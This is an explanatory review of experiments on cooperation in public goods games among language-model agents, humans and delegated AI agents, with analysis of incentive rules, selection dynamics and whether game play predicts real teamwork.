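The table gives the average scores when all six models are equally common, on the scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation.

| Rule | Score across the four dilemmas | Public goods payoff | Public goods score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 1.017 | 0.03 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 1.166 | 0.33 |
| Reputation, partners' own games only | 0.32 | 1.086 | 0.17 |
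| Reputation, with extra history | 0.23 | 1.051 | 0.10 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.237 | 0.47 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.438 | 0.88 |

Contracts were the only rule that worked better in the public goods game than on average. Repetition scored 0.77 in the prisoner's dilemma but only 0.33 in the public goods game, perhaps partly because GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often free-rode in the first round of the public goods game even when it was repeated. If players are drawn at random from the six models, at least one of these three appears in three-quarters of pairs and seven-eighths of three-player groups. A conditional cooperator in a larger group is therefore more likely to meet a free-rider and have a reason to stop contributing.

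A single player can also undermine mediation. Under the mediator described above, one player who doesn't delegate stops the other two from contributing. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, and some models proposed mediators that gave players no good reason to delegate. Contracts were easier to get right. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as profitable as keeping the token, whatever the others did.

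Players can earn unequal amounts even when the average is high, because contracts move points between them. Claude earned only 0.85 points per public goods game under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned by refusing to sign and keeping its token, while Qwen earned 1.78. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice with contracts. But Claude's average has a margin of error of 0.62, so a few games with large transfers could explain the result.

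Reputation worked worst, and the models seem to have misread the histories. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. In further tests with the prisoner's dilemma, lowering the chance of another round from 90% to 70% raised the average payoff from 1.32 to 1.54 in the simpler version of reputation. A selfish player should instead cooperate less when the game is likely to end soon, because a bad reputation then matters less.

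*A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, by Tewolde, suggests that the models understood some rules more easily than others. A contract states the new incentives directly, whereas a player given a list of past games has to work out what those games mean. This would also explain why the models did worse with the extra history. Tewolde cautions that CoopEval tested one or two versions of each rule, and that reputation might work better if players could first agree on what counts as good behavior.

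### What a high score measures

CoopEval instructed the models to maximise their own points, so a high score reflects skill at pursuing a selfish goal under rules that reward cooperation, not willingness to give something up. A selfish model should free-ride without a contract and contribute with the contract described above. In the public goods game, about 90% of the models' explanations mentioned maximising their own payoff.

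A model's own payoff is also a poor measure of how much it cooperates. When reputation was in place, both versions of Gemini were less inclined than the other models to free-ride in the first round. With the extra history, the reasoning version contributed more than it got back in the public goods game. It earned 0.95 points, less than a player who never contributed would have earned. Qwen earned 1.15, so anyone choosing the highest earner would have passed over Gemini.

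### Selecting the models that earn the most

People who deploy agents may switch to whichever model earns the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulate this with replicator dynamics, a method in which successful strategies become more common over time. Each model starts with one-sixth of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, the program calculates what every model would earn with partners drawn from the current population, then updates its share:

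> new share = old share × e^(0.1 × payoff), rescaled so that the shares add up to 1

The models themselves don't learn anything. Only the mix of models changes.

Without any extra rule, a player who contributes in a fifth of games earns about 0.1 points less per game than one who never does. GPT-4o's share therefore shrinks by about 1% per step relative to the others. It falls from 17% to about 7% after 100 steps and to roughly 1 in 110,000 after 1,000, which leaves a population of free-riders.

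When the rules reward cooperation, selection has the opposite effect. The average public goods payoff rose to 1.50, the payoff when everyone contributes, from 1.17 with repetition, 1.24 with mediation and 1.44 with contracts. The simulation doesn't cover reputation, because players under that rule have no fixed partners. In one example with contracts, Qwen went from second-highest earner to second-lowest, apparently because selection removed the partners it had profited from.

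The outcome can depend on the starting population, though. Suppose the repeated game has only free-riders, who never contribute, and trigger players, who contribute until someone keeps a token and then never contribute again. If there is always an 80% chance of another round, the first round has 20% of the weight in a player's average payoff.

| The other two players | Trigger player earns | Free-rider earns |
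|---|---|---|
| Two trigger players | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| One of each | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Two free-riders | 0.9 | 1.0 |

If x is the share of trigger players in a large population, their average advantage is

> 0.4 × x² − 0.1

This is positive only if x is greater than one half. Selection therefore spreads cooperation if trigger players start as the majority and eliminates it if they start as a minority. CoopEval's simulations all start with equal shares of six particular models, so they don't show that repetition would preserve cooperation in a population of mostly free-riders. In a small population playing the collective-risk game, switching to the highest-earning model favored one that tended to contribute less than its partners.

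### Messages and lessons

CoopEval leaves out non-binding messages because they don't change payoffs. But people contribute much more when they can talk, and Madmoun and Lahlou tested whether language models do too. Their groups of four combined Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, and players could send one another a single word.

The first game was a stag hunt, in which players do best by hunting a stag together but risk earning little if the others don't join in. Cooperation rose from 0% without messages to 96.7% with them. In groups made up of two pairs of related models, it rose from 52.2% to 100%. The models and payoffs were the same with and without messages, but a stag hunt is not a social dilemma. A player who expects the others to hunt the stag earns most by joining them, so players need only reassurance that the others will cooperate.

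Madmoun and Lahlou then allowed messages in a ten-round public goods game with punishment, where players' interests conflict. With 20 tokens per round and a multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. They report that players who signaled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

Without punishment, each player would earn an average of 200 tokens plus 120 times the contribution rate over ten rounds. Players should have earned about 258 tokens each in groups contributing 48%, and about 285 in groups contributing 71%. If the reported rates cover all ten rounds, punishment reduced each player's earnings by about 73 tokens without messages and 158 with them. Players in both sets of groups would have earned more, 200 tokens each, if everyone had contributed nothing and punished nobody.

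At a multiplier of 4.0, where a player loses nothing by contributing, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100% and payoffs from 457.9 tokens to 480. Madmoun and Lahlou call this optimal, but ten rounds of full contributions without punishment would pay 800 tokens. Either these groups kept punishing one another heavily or the two sets of figures measure different things.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to teach the models by having them play simpler games first. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record and wrote strategic lessons, which the program added to the players' next prompts. Each condition had about 30 trials, and every trial ended with the ten-round game, which included punishment and used a multiplier of 1.6.

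| Preparation | Average payoff in the final game |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| A three-round public goods game | 199.0 |
| Two prisoner's dilemmas and a short public goods game, in random order | 182.0 |
| The same three games, from simplest to hardest | 153.6 |
| The same three games, with neutral advice instead of strategic lessons | 251.1 |

Added text changed how the same models played the same dilemma. The fullest preparation reduced payoffs by 27.4%, apparently because of the strategic lessons. Players who went through the same games but received only general advice, such as to consider their options carefully, earned the most. What the researchers call learned pessimism appeared in 62% of players' explanations with the strategic lessons, compared with under 5% with the general advice. One player cited the earlier prisoner's dilemmas as a reason to defect from the first round.

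Smaller differences in this table are less reliable. The untrained groups averaged 211.7 tokens here but 184.4 in the message experiment, in what appears to be the same game without messages. That gap is larger than the apparent effect of playing a three-round game first. The reported cooperation rate of 0% for both the strategic lessons and the neutral advice is also puzzling. A payoff of 251.1 requires players to contribute at least 43% of their tokens on average, so the 0% can't refer to average contributions over the whole game.

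### Rewarding effort directly

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, use the public goods game to design a team of models rather than to test one. Three small models answer a question in turn, and the last model's answer counts as the team's. In one version, each model sees only the answer before its own, while in the other it sees all earlier answers. A model's contribution is the quality of its answer, and its cost is the computing it uses. The reward is

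> reward = − cost + (ρ/n) × C − penalty + γ × (c/B) × C

where c is the score of the model's own answer, C is the score of the team's answer, B is the score the team must reach, n is the number of models, and ρ and γ set the size of the shared return and the bonus. The penalty applies only if C is below B.

The first three terms form a public goods game with a target. The last term is a bonus for a model's own good work, and the bonus is larger when the team does well. Liang and colleagues prove that, if ρ, γ and the penalty are large enough, the game has one equilibrium, in which every model contributes and the team reaches its target.

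This design removes the dilemma. The proof requires ρ/n to be greater than the cost of raising an answer's score by one more point. The last model's score is also the team's score, so its share of the return alone exceeds that cost. This is like setting the multiplier above the group size in the ordinary game. Earlier models affect the team's score only indirectly, but the bonus rewards their own scores too. The proof also assumes that every answer has a score above zero, so the result that every model contributes something partly follows from this assumption.

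The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train a controller for each model that adjusts how the model writes its answers. They then compared teams with and without the whole system on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Team | Answers each model sees | MMLU, without → with | GSM8K, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Previous one | 72% → 78% | 79% → 93% |
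| Three copies of Qwen3-8B | Previous one | 71% → 78% | 77% → 94% |
| Three different models | All earlier ones | 71% → 72% | 77% → 96% |
| Three copies of Qwen3-8B | All earlier ones | 68% → 80% | 74% → 95% |

The system helped in every case, but the gains on GSM8K look large partly because the teams without it scored poorly. Qwen3-8B alone got 92% with a few worked examples in its prompt. The comparison also can't show whether the public goods reward was needed, because the other teams apparently lacked the whole system, not just the reward. A useful control would train the same team with a reward based only on the accuracy of its final answer.

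A poor result from such a team isn't necessarily due to free-riding. When the smallest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, answered last and saw only the previous answer, accuracy on GSM8K fell to between 66% and 71%, compared with 91% to 95% in the other orders. The small model may have contributed as much as it could and still changed correct answers to wrong ones.

### Selecting successful groups

Copying the most successful individuals in a public goods game favors free-riding, but copying the most successful groups can favor contributing. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* tests this with strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, some with a selfish attitude and others with a collective one. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over and welfare collapsed. In groups of four, selection between groups preserved some cooperation in the public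 goods game and a shared-resource game, but not in a collective-risk game.

Group size may matter because large groups differ less from one another. If half of a population contributes and groups form at random, the share of contributors has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across groups of four but only about 6 points across groups of 64. This leaves much less variation for selection between groups to act on. The dilemma stays the same in these simulations while the population of strategies changes.

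When cooperation rises over generations, selection may not be the cause. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language models play a game about giving to others for ten generations. The half that earned more survived each generation and advised the newcomers, who then wrote their own strategies. According to the summary in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5. But a model might make strategies more generous whenever it rewrites them, regardless of which agents survive. The same paper adds a neutral condition without selection to its own experiment to separate this effect from that of selection.

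## Groups of people and AI agents

In a group that includes people, an AI agent may be acting for its owner. Its contribution then depends partly on the owner's wishes, and the owner may gain or lose as a result. The people in the group may also contribute differently because an agent is present or because they suspect that others are taking its advice.

### Knowing that others may consult AI

Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) tested the effect of that suspicion in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*. In April 2026, 241 people from the University of Bonn's participant pool played a single round online in groups of four. Each person had the usual 20 tokens, worth 10 euro cents each, and the marginal per-capita return was the usual 0.4. Each person was randomly assigned to one of three conditions.

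| Condition | People | Mean contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may use AI | 81 | 9.53 |
| The player may not use AI, but some others may | 80 | 7.39 |
| The player may use AI, and so may some others | 80 | 7.06 |

Players in the first two conditions had no AI and differed only in what they knew about the others. That knowledge lowered contributions by 2.14 tokens, or 22%. (Atella-Suri and Kube give 29% because they divide by the lower figure.) The difference is about 0.29 standard deviations, but the experiment had a good chance of detecting only effects of 0.4 or more. The difference was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but the reported means and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 4.4 tokens.

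The players also answered questions about the rest of their group:

| Measure | Nobody may use AI | Others may use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the others, from 1 to 11 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| What the others consider an appropriate contribution | 8.64 | 6.61 |
| What the player considers appropriate | 7.26 | 6.47 |
| What the others will actually contribute | 7.79 | 7.28 |

Only the differences in closeness and in the others' presumed standards were significant. People thought that group members with access to AI would approve of lower contributions, but did not expect them to contribute much less. Atella-Suri and Kube suggest that these beliefs partly explain the fall, though their analysis gives this little support. If beliefs were the reason, the gap should shrink between people who hold the same beliefs, but it was about 2.5 tokens after they controlled for all three.

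The mix of player types hardly changed. The strategy method classified 73% of players as conditional cooperators when nobody could use AI and 80% when others could, and the share of free-riders was 12% and 13%. But the conditional cooperators responded less strongly to their partners when others could use AI. They added about 0.80 tokens for each extra token that their partners contributed on average, compared with about 0.94 when nobody could use AI.

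Some players may have been reacting to unequal rules rather than to AI, since they had just learned that they were banned from using AI while some others were not. Contributions were just as low among players who could use AI themselves, which counts against this explanation. A control group whose partners could consult a friend or use a calculator would test it better.

Whether AI advice favors free-riding depends on the model. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two chatbots 100 times each how much to contribute. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast did so 43 times and recommended contributing all 20 tokens 54 times. The experiment did not verify who used AI, so the average of 7.06 does not show how such advice affects the people who receive it.

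In *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, Babin and Chauhan (2026) compared advice from people with advice from AI. Human advice raised public goods contributions by 19% and appealed more to norms, while AI advice focused more on risk and strategy. A further experiment, listed in the AEA RCT Registry as *AI Assistance, Social Preferences, and Beliefs in Economic Games*, is due to run until the end of December 2026. Its participants make each decision without AI and then again with the option of consulting it, so some may change their contributions simply because they are deciding a second time.

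### An agent in one of the seats

Labels seem to matter less once people can see what an agent does. In *Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had 236 people play a repeated game in groups of three people and one bot, telling some groups that the bot was a human and others that it was an AI. Cooperation depended on how group members behaved, not on the label. Smith's student thesis, *Beyond Human Players*, also found that knowing about an AI opponent did not significantly change how much people invested. ChatGPT gave more than the people did, and people tended to exploit generous players, human or not.

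In two-player games, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people cooperated less when they knew that ChatGPT had taken over their partner's decision, but found no such drop when people were unsure whether they were dealing with a person or a model. This is hard to reconcile with the Bonn experiment, in which the possibility of AI advice alone lowered contributions. The settings differ, because in Bonn a person always made the final choice and players knew that access to AI was unequal. The Bonn estimate is also quite uncertain, so the Bonn effect needs to be replicated.

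People can cooperate more with a fair AI agent than with a more generous one. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,152 people played social dilemmas with language models and could communicate with them. The models had selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair ones, which occasionally broke their promises as people do, got as much cooperation as people get from one another.

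### Simulated owners and their agents

Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, asked which rules for AI agents would make it advantageous for the other players to contribute. They used an evolutionary model with 1,024 simulated players and no human participants. Each player is little more than a probability of contributing its one token. Players with higher scores leave more copies in the next generation, and 1% of players mutate. The researchers ran each condition 100 times, for 10,000 generations each time.

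Each player takes a turn as the central player in a group of five, and only the central player's score counts. AI agents replace some of that player's four neighbours. Without agents, contributing is worthwhile only if the multiplier is at least 5. The researchers then tried three policies for the agents.

Agents that always contribute did not make the simulated players more cooperative. At a multiplier of 3, a player gets back only 0.6 of each token it contributes, whatever the agents do. Total contributions rise only because the agents themselves contribute. For example, if half of the neighbours are agents and every player free-rides, the group still contributes 40% of its tokens. Unlike the simulated players, many real people are conditional cooperators, so the result does not predict how people would respond to generous agents.

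Under another policy, each player has a second number that sets how often the agents around it contribute, and selection acts on both numbers. The table shows what a player gains or loses at a multiplier of 3 if all four of its neighbours are agents.

| | Agents contribute | Agents contribute nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Owner contributes | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Owner contributes nothing | 2.4 | 0 |

When an agent contributes a token, its owner receives 0.6 tokens at the agent's expense. When the owner contributes a token, the owner also gets 0.6 back but has to pay for the token. Owners therefore score highest when they set their agents to contribute but contribute nothing themselves, and selection favors this combination whenever the multiplier is below 5. Hintze and Adami compare it to a driver who programs an automated car to let them merge. The automated car has to wait, and the driver loses nothing.

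The result depends on who pays for the agents' tokens. If the owner had to pay, making the four agents contribute would cost 4 tokens and bring in 2.4, so a selfish owner would stop them. The model only shows which strategy earns more under its assumptions, although a news report, The Brighter Side's *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society*, describes humans seizing the opportunity to exploit their agents.

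The policy that worked was imitation, in which the agents contribute whenever the central player does. If a is the share of neighbours who are agents, a player who contributes adds 1 + 4a tokens to the pool instead of 1, and gets back one-fifth of the multiplied amount. Contributing therefore pays if

> m × (1 + 4a) / 5 ≥ 1, or m ≥ 5 / (1 + 4a)

| Share of neighbours who are agents | Multiplier at which contributing pays |
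|---|---|
| 0% | 5 |
| 25% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.67 |
| 75% | 1.25 |
| 100% | 1 |

The simulations matched this formula, but it assumes that agents can copy a choice perfectly in the same round and that they have only one player to copy. Suppose instead that a group has two people and three agents, and each agent contributes the average of the two people's contributions. One person's token then brings in only 1.5 tokens from the agents, so the necessary multiplier rises from 1.25 to 2. Somebody would also have to supply the agents' tokens, and no player's score in the model includes that cost.

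### People who delegate their contributions

In laboratory studies of delegation, the agent usually plays in its owner's place, so the owner pays for its contributions and keeps what is left. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used the same collective-risk game as Huynh and colleagues, with the risk set at 90%.

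| Who played | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 66.7% |
| Agents that people chose from a set of five | 15 | 86.7% |
| Agents that people configured | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

Delegation seems to have helped, but the samples are small. Two more successes would have raised the all-human groups' success rate to 83%. Payoffs also varied more when agents played. Only about 8% of the 48 people who configured an agent used it to free-ride by contributing nothing in every round, while 41% made it compensate when the others contributed too little.

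Most owners nevertheless said they would rather play for themselves next time. In the mixed groups that failed, 12 of the 15 people thought humans had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed very slightly more.

A larger experiment found that delegation can make a group less likely to succeed. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) put 460 people into groups of four with a target of 80 units. The risk of loss was 50%, the level at which contributing a fair share breaks even. Owners chose their agent's first contribution and filled in a table of its responses to the others' average contribution in the previous round. They could also set a pool size at which the agent would switch to a second table.

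In the first game, 37 of 44 groups of people reached the target (84%), compared with 42 of 71 groups of agents (59%). The gap was widest when players had five possible contributions per round instead of three, with people succeeding 91% of the time and agents about half the time. The agents weren't less generous overall, and with three options their groups contributed more than the human groups did, averaging 91.8 units, well above the target. But their totals varied much more. People can adjust when they see that the pool is a few units short, while an agent follows the table its owner filled in before the game.

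The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (2024) had used an evolutionary model to suggest that choosing the wrong delegate does less harm than making mistakes during play. The experiment offers some support for a different advantage of delegation. When the participants unexpectedly got a second game, owners whose groups had failed made their agents contribute more, while human groups that had failed tended to contribute less. But only seven human groups had failed, so the evidence about them is weak.

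Researchers have begun to study language models as delegates, but not yet in a public goods game. *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026), from the German research centre RC Trust, gives first results from a project by Terrucha and Köbis designed for 3,200 people. Some participants delegate by writing a prompt for a language model, while others write rules, set goals or choose training data. Delegation increased giving in the dictator game but reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and two other games. People were more likely to delegate again if doing so had earned them more. The centre has not published separate figures for language models, so the effect of delegating to one by prompt is still unclear.

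Delegating may also change what people are willing to do. Dvorak and colleagues found that people often handed decisions to ChatGPT, especially when its involvement was hidden. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) report in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that people can be more dishonest when they delegate to AI. Experimenters could separate the effect of advice from that of giving up control by borrowing the design of *Choose Your Agent* (2026). In that study, 243 people bargained in groups of three, using the same underlying model as an adviser that made suggestions, a coach that commented on their ideas or a delegate that acted for them.

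### Scoring the agent and its owner

When an agent acts for someone, experimenters need to record its contribution, its owner's instruction, and who pays for the contribution and receives the payoff. The contribution alone can be misleading even if the agent follows its instruction perfectly. Most agents in the experiment by Terrucha and colleagues contributed about the same amount in every round, but only 16 of 284 owners had programmed an agent that ignored what the others did, so the same agents might have contributed quite different amounts in other groups.

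With a language model, the agent may also misread its instruction or fail to follow it. Suppose that an agent contributes nothing in four different situations:

| Owner's instruction | Others' average contribution | Likely reason for the zero |
|---|---|---|
| Earn me as much as possible | 20 | The owner's goal |
| Match the others' last contribution | 0 | The partners' behavior |
| Contribute everything | 20 | The agent's failure to follow the instruction |
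| None | 20 | The agent's own default |

An experimenter who sees only the contributions would count all four as free-riding by the agent. The experimenter should therefore record the exact prompt and any later changes the owner makes to it.

Payoffs matter because one owner may have agents in several seats. If an owner pays the contributions and collects the payoffs for s seats, each token contributed costs the owner 1 and returns s × m/N. In the four-player game with a multiplier of 1.6, that return is 0.4 tokens for one seat, 0.8 for two and 1.2 for three. A selfish owner of three seats should therefore have all three agents contribute everything. If the fourth player free-rides, the owner collects 72 tokens, compared with 60 if the three agents contribute nothing. Scored seat by seat, the three agents appear generous because each earns 20 tokens less than the free-rider, even though they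 are following their owner's most profitable strategy.

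## Whether behaviour in the game predicts behaviour outside it

An organisation choosing a model for a team of agents wants to know whether a model that contributes in the game will also do its share of real work. Economists have studied the same question in people for over two decades. They find that, on average, people's choices in such games only weakly predict what they do elsewhere, though the prediction is better when the setting resembles the game. Kumar and colleagues have since studied the question in 41 language models, but their results are hard to interpret.

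### Fishermen and forest users

Some of the clearest links come from people whose work depends on a shared natural resource. In *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience*, Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011) studied 114 fishermen on a lake in north-eastern Brazil where anyone may fish. Each fisherman chooses the size of the holes in his shrimp traps and nets. Smaller holes catch more now but also take young animals before they have grown, which leaves less for everyone later. The fishermen also played a public goods game, and those who contributed more tended to use larger holes. More patient fishermen also exploited the lake less, which makes sense because larger holes protect a fisherman's own future catch as well as other people's.

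Cavalcanti and Leibbrandt (2017) found that fishermen who contributed more in the game also said they were more likely to denounce free-riders. This is weaker evidence because it relies on what the fishermen said about themselves.

In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Rustagi and colleagues (2010) compared 49 groups in Ethiopia that each manage a forest. They used the game to measure the share of conditional cooperators in each group, meaning people who cooperate only if others do, and asked members how much time they spent monitoring the forest. Groups with more conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully. Monitoring was one of the main ways these members kept others cooperating, and they had good reason to do it because their own cooperation depended on what others did.

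The comparison doesn't prove that conditional cooperators caused the success, because people whose forest is doing well have seen cooperation work and may have become more willing to cooperate in the game. In later work on Ethiopian forests, Rustagi found that successful cooperation required both formal rules and civic-minded people to enforce them. The effects appeared among young broadleaf trees, which cattle eat, but not among conifers, which cattle avoid. This suggests that the difference came from how people managed their cattle rather than from better soil or weather.

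### Requests for help outside a London laboratory

*On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) lists 14 earlier studies that compared behaviour in a public goods game with behaviour or attitudes outside it. By its summary, six found a link, six found none and two had mixed results. Even this record may overstate how often there is a link, because researchers are more likely to write up and publish a study that finds one than a study that doesn't.

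They therefore compared several games with several kinds of behaviour in the same people. They recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students, for three sessions in one week. In the second session, participants played seven games once each, including a four-player public goods game with £10 per player and a multiplier of 2. After the third session, each participant left the laboratory with £30 in cash and met a research assistant who asked for help or money. The participants did not know that this was part of the experiment.

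| Request | People | Share who agreed | Correlation with contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry boxes to the basement | 50 | 88% | 0.14 |
| Lend a phone | 44 | 70% | −0.04 |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% | −0.03 |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% | 0.02 |
| Give to the laboratory's research fund | 48 | 50% | −0.08 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant. The samples are small, so the first result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.40. But combining the three requests for money gives 180 people and a correlation of −0.02, which makes a true correlation much above 0.13 unlikely. Contributions correlated with choices in most of the other games; the correlation with giving in the dictator game, for example, was 0.36. People were therefore fairly consistent within the laboratory, but this consistency did not extend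 to the requests outside it. The version published in 2019 reaches the same conclusion.

*Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) pooled earlier research on games of this kind. Of the correlations between behaviour in the game and behaviour outside it, 39.7% were statistically significant. The average correlation was 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. If both measures followed a bell curve, someone who gave more than average in the game would have a 54% chance of being more helpful than average outside it, compared with 50% for someone picked at random.

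Researchers often compare a single choice in the game with a single choice outside it, and chance affects both, which lowers the measured correlation. If half of the variation in each measure were noise, a true correlation of 0.28 would show up as 0.14. Repeated measurements would reduce the noise, and they are much easier to make with a language model than with a person.

### Making the game resemble the setting

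Goeschl, Kettner and colleagues (2020), in *How much can we learn about voluntary climate action*, had people play a public goods game and also decide how much to pay for real cuts in carbon dioxide emissions. With the usual payoffs, the two choices were uncorrelated. The researchers then made the game more like climate change by varying the group size, lowering the return from each token and making the benefits unequal. The correlations rose, especially among students. Non-students contributed more in both tasks, but their choices in the game predicted their emissions choices less well.

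Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested how well the dictator game predicts people's responses to requests for charity donations. They made the game more like the request in stages, first by using a recipient in real need, then by having players earn the money, and finally by adding a face-to-face meeting. The correlation with donations rose sharply, but the changes did not help to predict whether the same people would look up information about volunteering. The revised game was therefore a better guide to how people respond to donation requests, but not to how helpful they are in general.

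Resemblance may also explain why the fishermen's contributions were informative and the Londoners' were not, since the fishermen faced a shared-resource problem every day. But this argument is easy to make after seeing the results. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) points out that researchers have had no agreed guide to which settings a game should predict, so they can explain a link by analogy and dismiss a missing link by saying the game was never meant for that setting. To provide a guide, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla reviewed the settings researchers associate with each game and surveyed experimental economists. In leading economics journals, papers on public goods games most often mentioned group and team dynamics and the design of pay and sanctions.

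### Forty-one models in scientific teams

Kumar and colleagues tried to predict how well language models perform in teams. They used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. In each of six games, ten copies of a model played in two groups of five, usually for five rounds. The researchers ran 50 games per model in the standard set-up, which measures play far more reliably than one choice by one person.

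In one public goods game, each player divides 10 tokens among a private account, a pool for their own group and a global pool for all ten players. Contributions to the group pool are multiplied by 2, and contributions to the global pool are multiplied by 1.5.

| Where one token goes | Returned to the player | To the other four in the group | To the other group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private account | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
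| Group pool | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 2 |
| Global pool | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

A selfish player keeps everything. If all ten players do this, each ends the round with 10 tokens, compared with 15 if they put everything into the global pool and 20 if they use their group pools.

Kumar and colleagues score each model by its average contribution to the group pool, so a low score doesn't always mean free-riding. A model that put all its tokens into the global pool would score zero, even though it would give up 8.5 tokens a round after its own return, compared with 6 if it put them all into the group pool. The standard prompt printed in the paper also gives the group size as 8, but the game has ten players in two groups of five. A player who believed the prompt would expect to get back 0.25 tokens for each token contributed to the group pool, instead of 0.4.

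The researchers then had the same models write scientific reports. Each run used copies of one model in four teams, which worked in turn on data, modelling, evaluation and writing. Each team had two or three agents, and all four teams shared a pool of credits worth between $0.50 and $10. The teams analysed artificial datasets, such as records of animal populations or industrial sensors, whose true patterns the researchers knew. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each report was accurate, methodologically sound and complete. The researchers grouped the 17,388 runs into 3,473 combinations of model and conditions.

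The table shows how much a report's score changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a model scored one standard deviation higher in a game. Each figure is adjusted for the other five games, model size, whether the model was a reasoning version, scores on three ability tests and the conditions of the run.

| Higher game score means | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing more to the group pool | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
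| Withdrawing more for team production | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Taking more from a shared pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Taking more when players can punish | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Making more effort when the lowest effort counts | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Contributing more in a collective-risk game | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |

Models that contributed more in the public goods game wrote reports that were less accurate and much less complete, but of higher quality. If contributions measured a general willingness to help a team, we would expect these models to write more complete reports. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that cooperative play predicts better teamwork, mainly because models that made more effort in the fifth game wrote more accurate reports, and models that withdrew more in the team-production game did worse on all three measures.

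### What withdrawal means in the team-production game

The team-production result is the most consistent in the table, but it's unclear what it says about cooperation. This is the O-Ring game mentioned earlier, in which withdrawals are costly investments rather than free-riding. Each group's output depends on multiplying its members' investments together, and all ten players earn a reward of 20 tokens each if both groups produce at least 50 units. If everyone withdraws w, each group produces

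> 1,000 × (200 − 10w)/200 × (w/10)⁵

| Everyone withdraws | Output per group | Each player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 23 | −5 |
| 6 | 54 | 14 |
| 10 | 500 | 10 |

If everyone else withdraws 6, the best common choice, a player who withdraws only 5 reduces their group's output to about 46, and everyone loses the reward. So even a selfish player should withdraw 6. A player who withdraws 10 is not being greedy, because the extra units cost them 4 tokens and earn them nothing.

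Kumar and colleagues describe low withdrawals as conserving resources, but they state in their abstract that models which invest in team production write better reports. Investing in this game means withdrawing, yet the coefficient associates higher withdrawals with worse reports. The models with high withdrawals may have withdrawn more than the team needed, which would be a failure of calculation rather than of cooperation.

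Other games support this explanation. Several small models chose numbers close to the maximum almost regardless of the rules. They took 9.5 to 10 tokens from the shared pool, which looks selfish, and contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round in the collective-risk game, which looks generous. Over ten rounds, ten players contributing at that rate would supply about nine times the 100 tokens the group needed. If these models also chose large numbers in the public goods game, high contributions there would partly identify models that don't adapt to the rules, and such models might well write worse reports.

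### How strong the statistical evidence is

The 3,473 observations make the results look more precise than they are. A model's game scores are the same in all its observations, so only 41 models provide evidence about the link between games and reports. These models come from just 12 families, and some are the same model with reasoning on or off. The regression uses these 41 models to estimate 11 coefficients for characteristics that differ only between models: the six games, three ability tests, size and reasoning.

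The regression for the reports also has no separate term for each model, although the researchers included one when they analysed play in the games. If a model writes unusually good reports for a reason that the other variables miss, its observations will tend to share that advantage. The regression treats them as independent, which makes the uncertainty intervals too narrow. A rough correction multiplies the width of each interval by

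> √(1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of observations per model, about 85 on average, and ρ is the share of the unexplained variation that comes from differences between models. If ρ is 0.2, the intervals should be about 4.2 times as wide.

| Result | Published 95% interval | Interval if ρ is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group contribution and accuracy | −0.070 to −0.034 | −0.128 to 0.024 |
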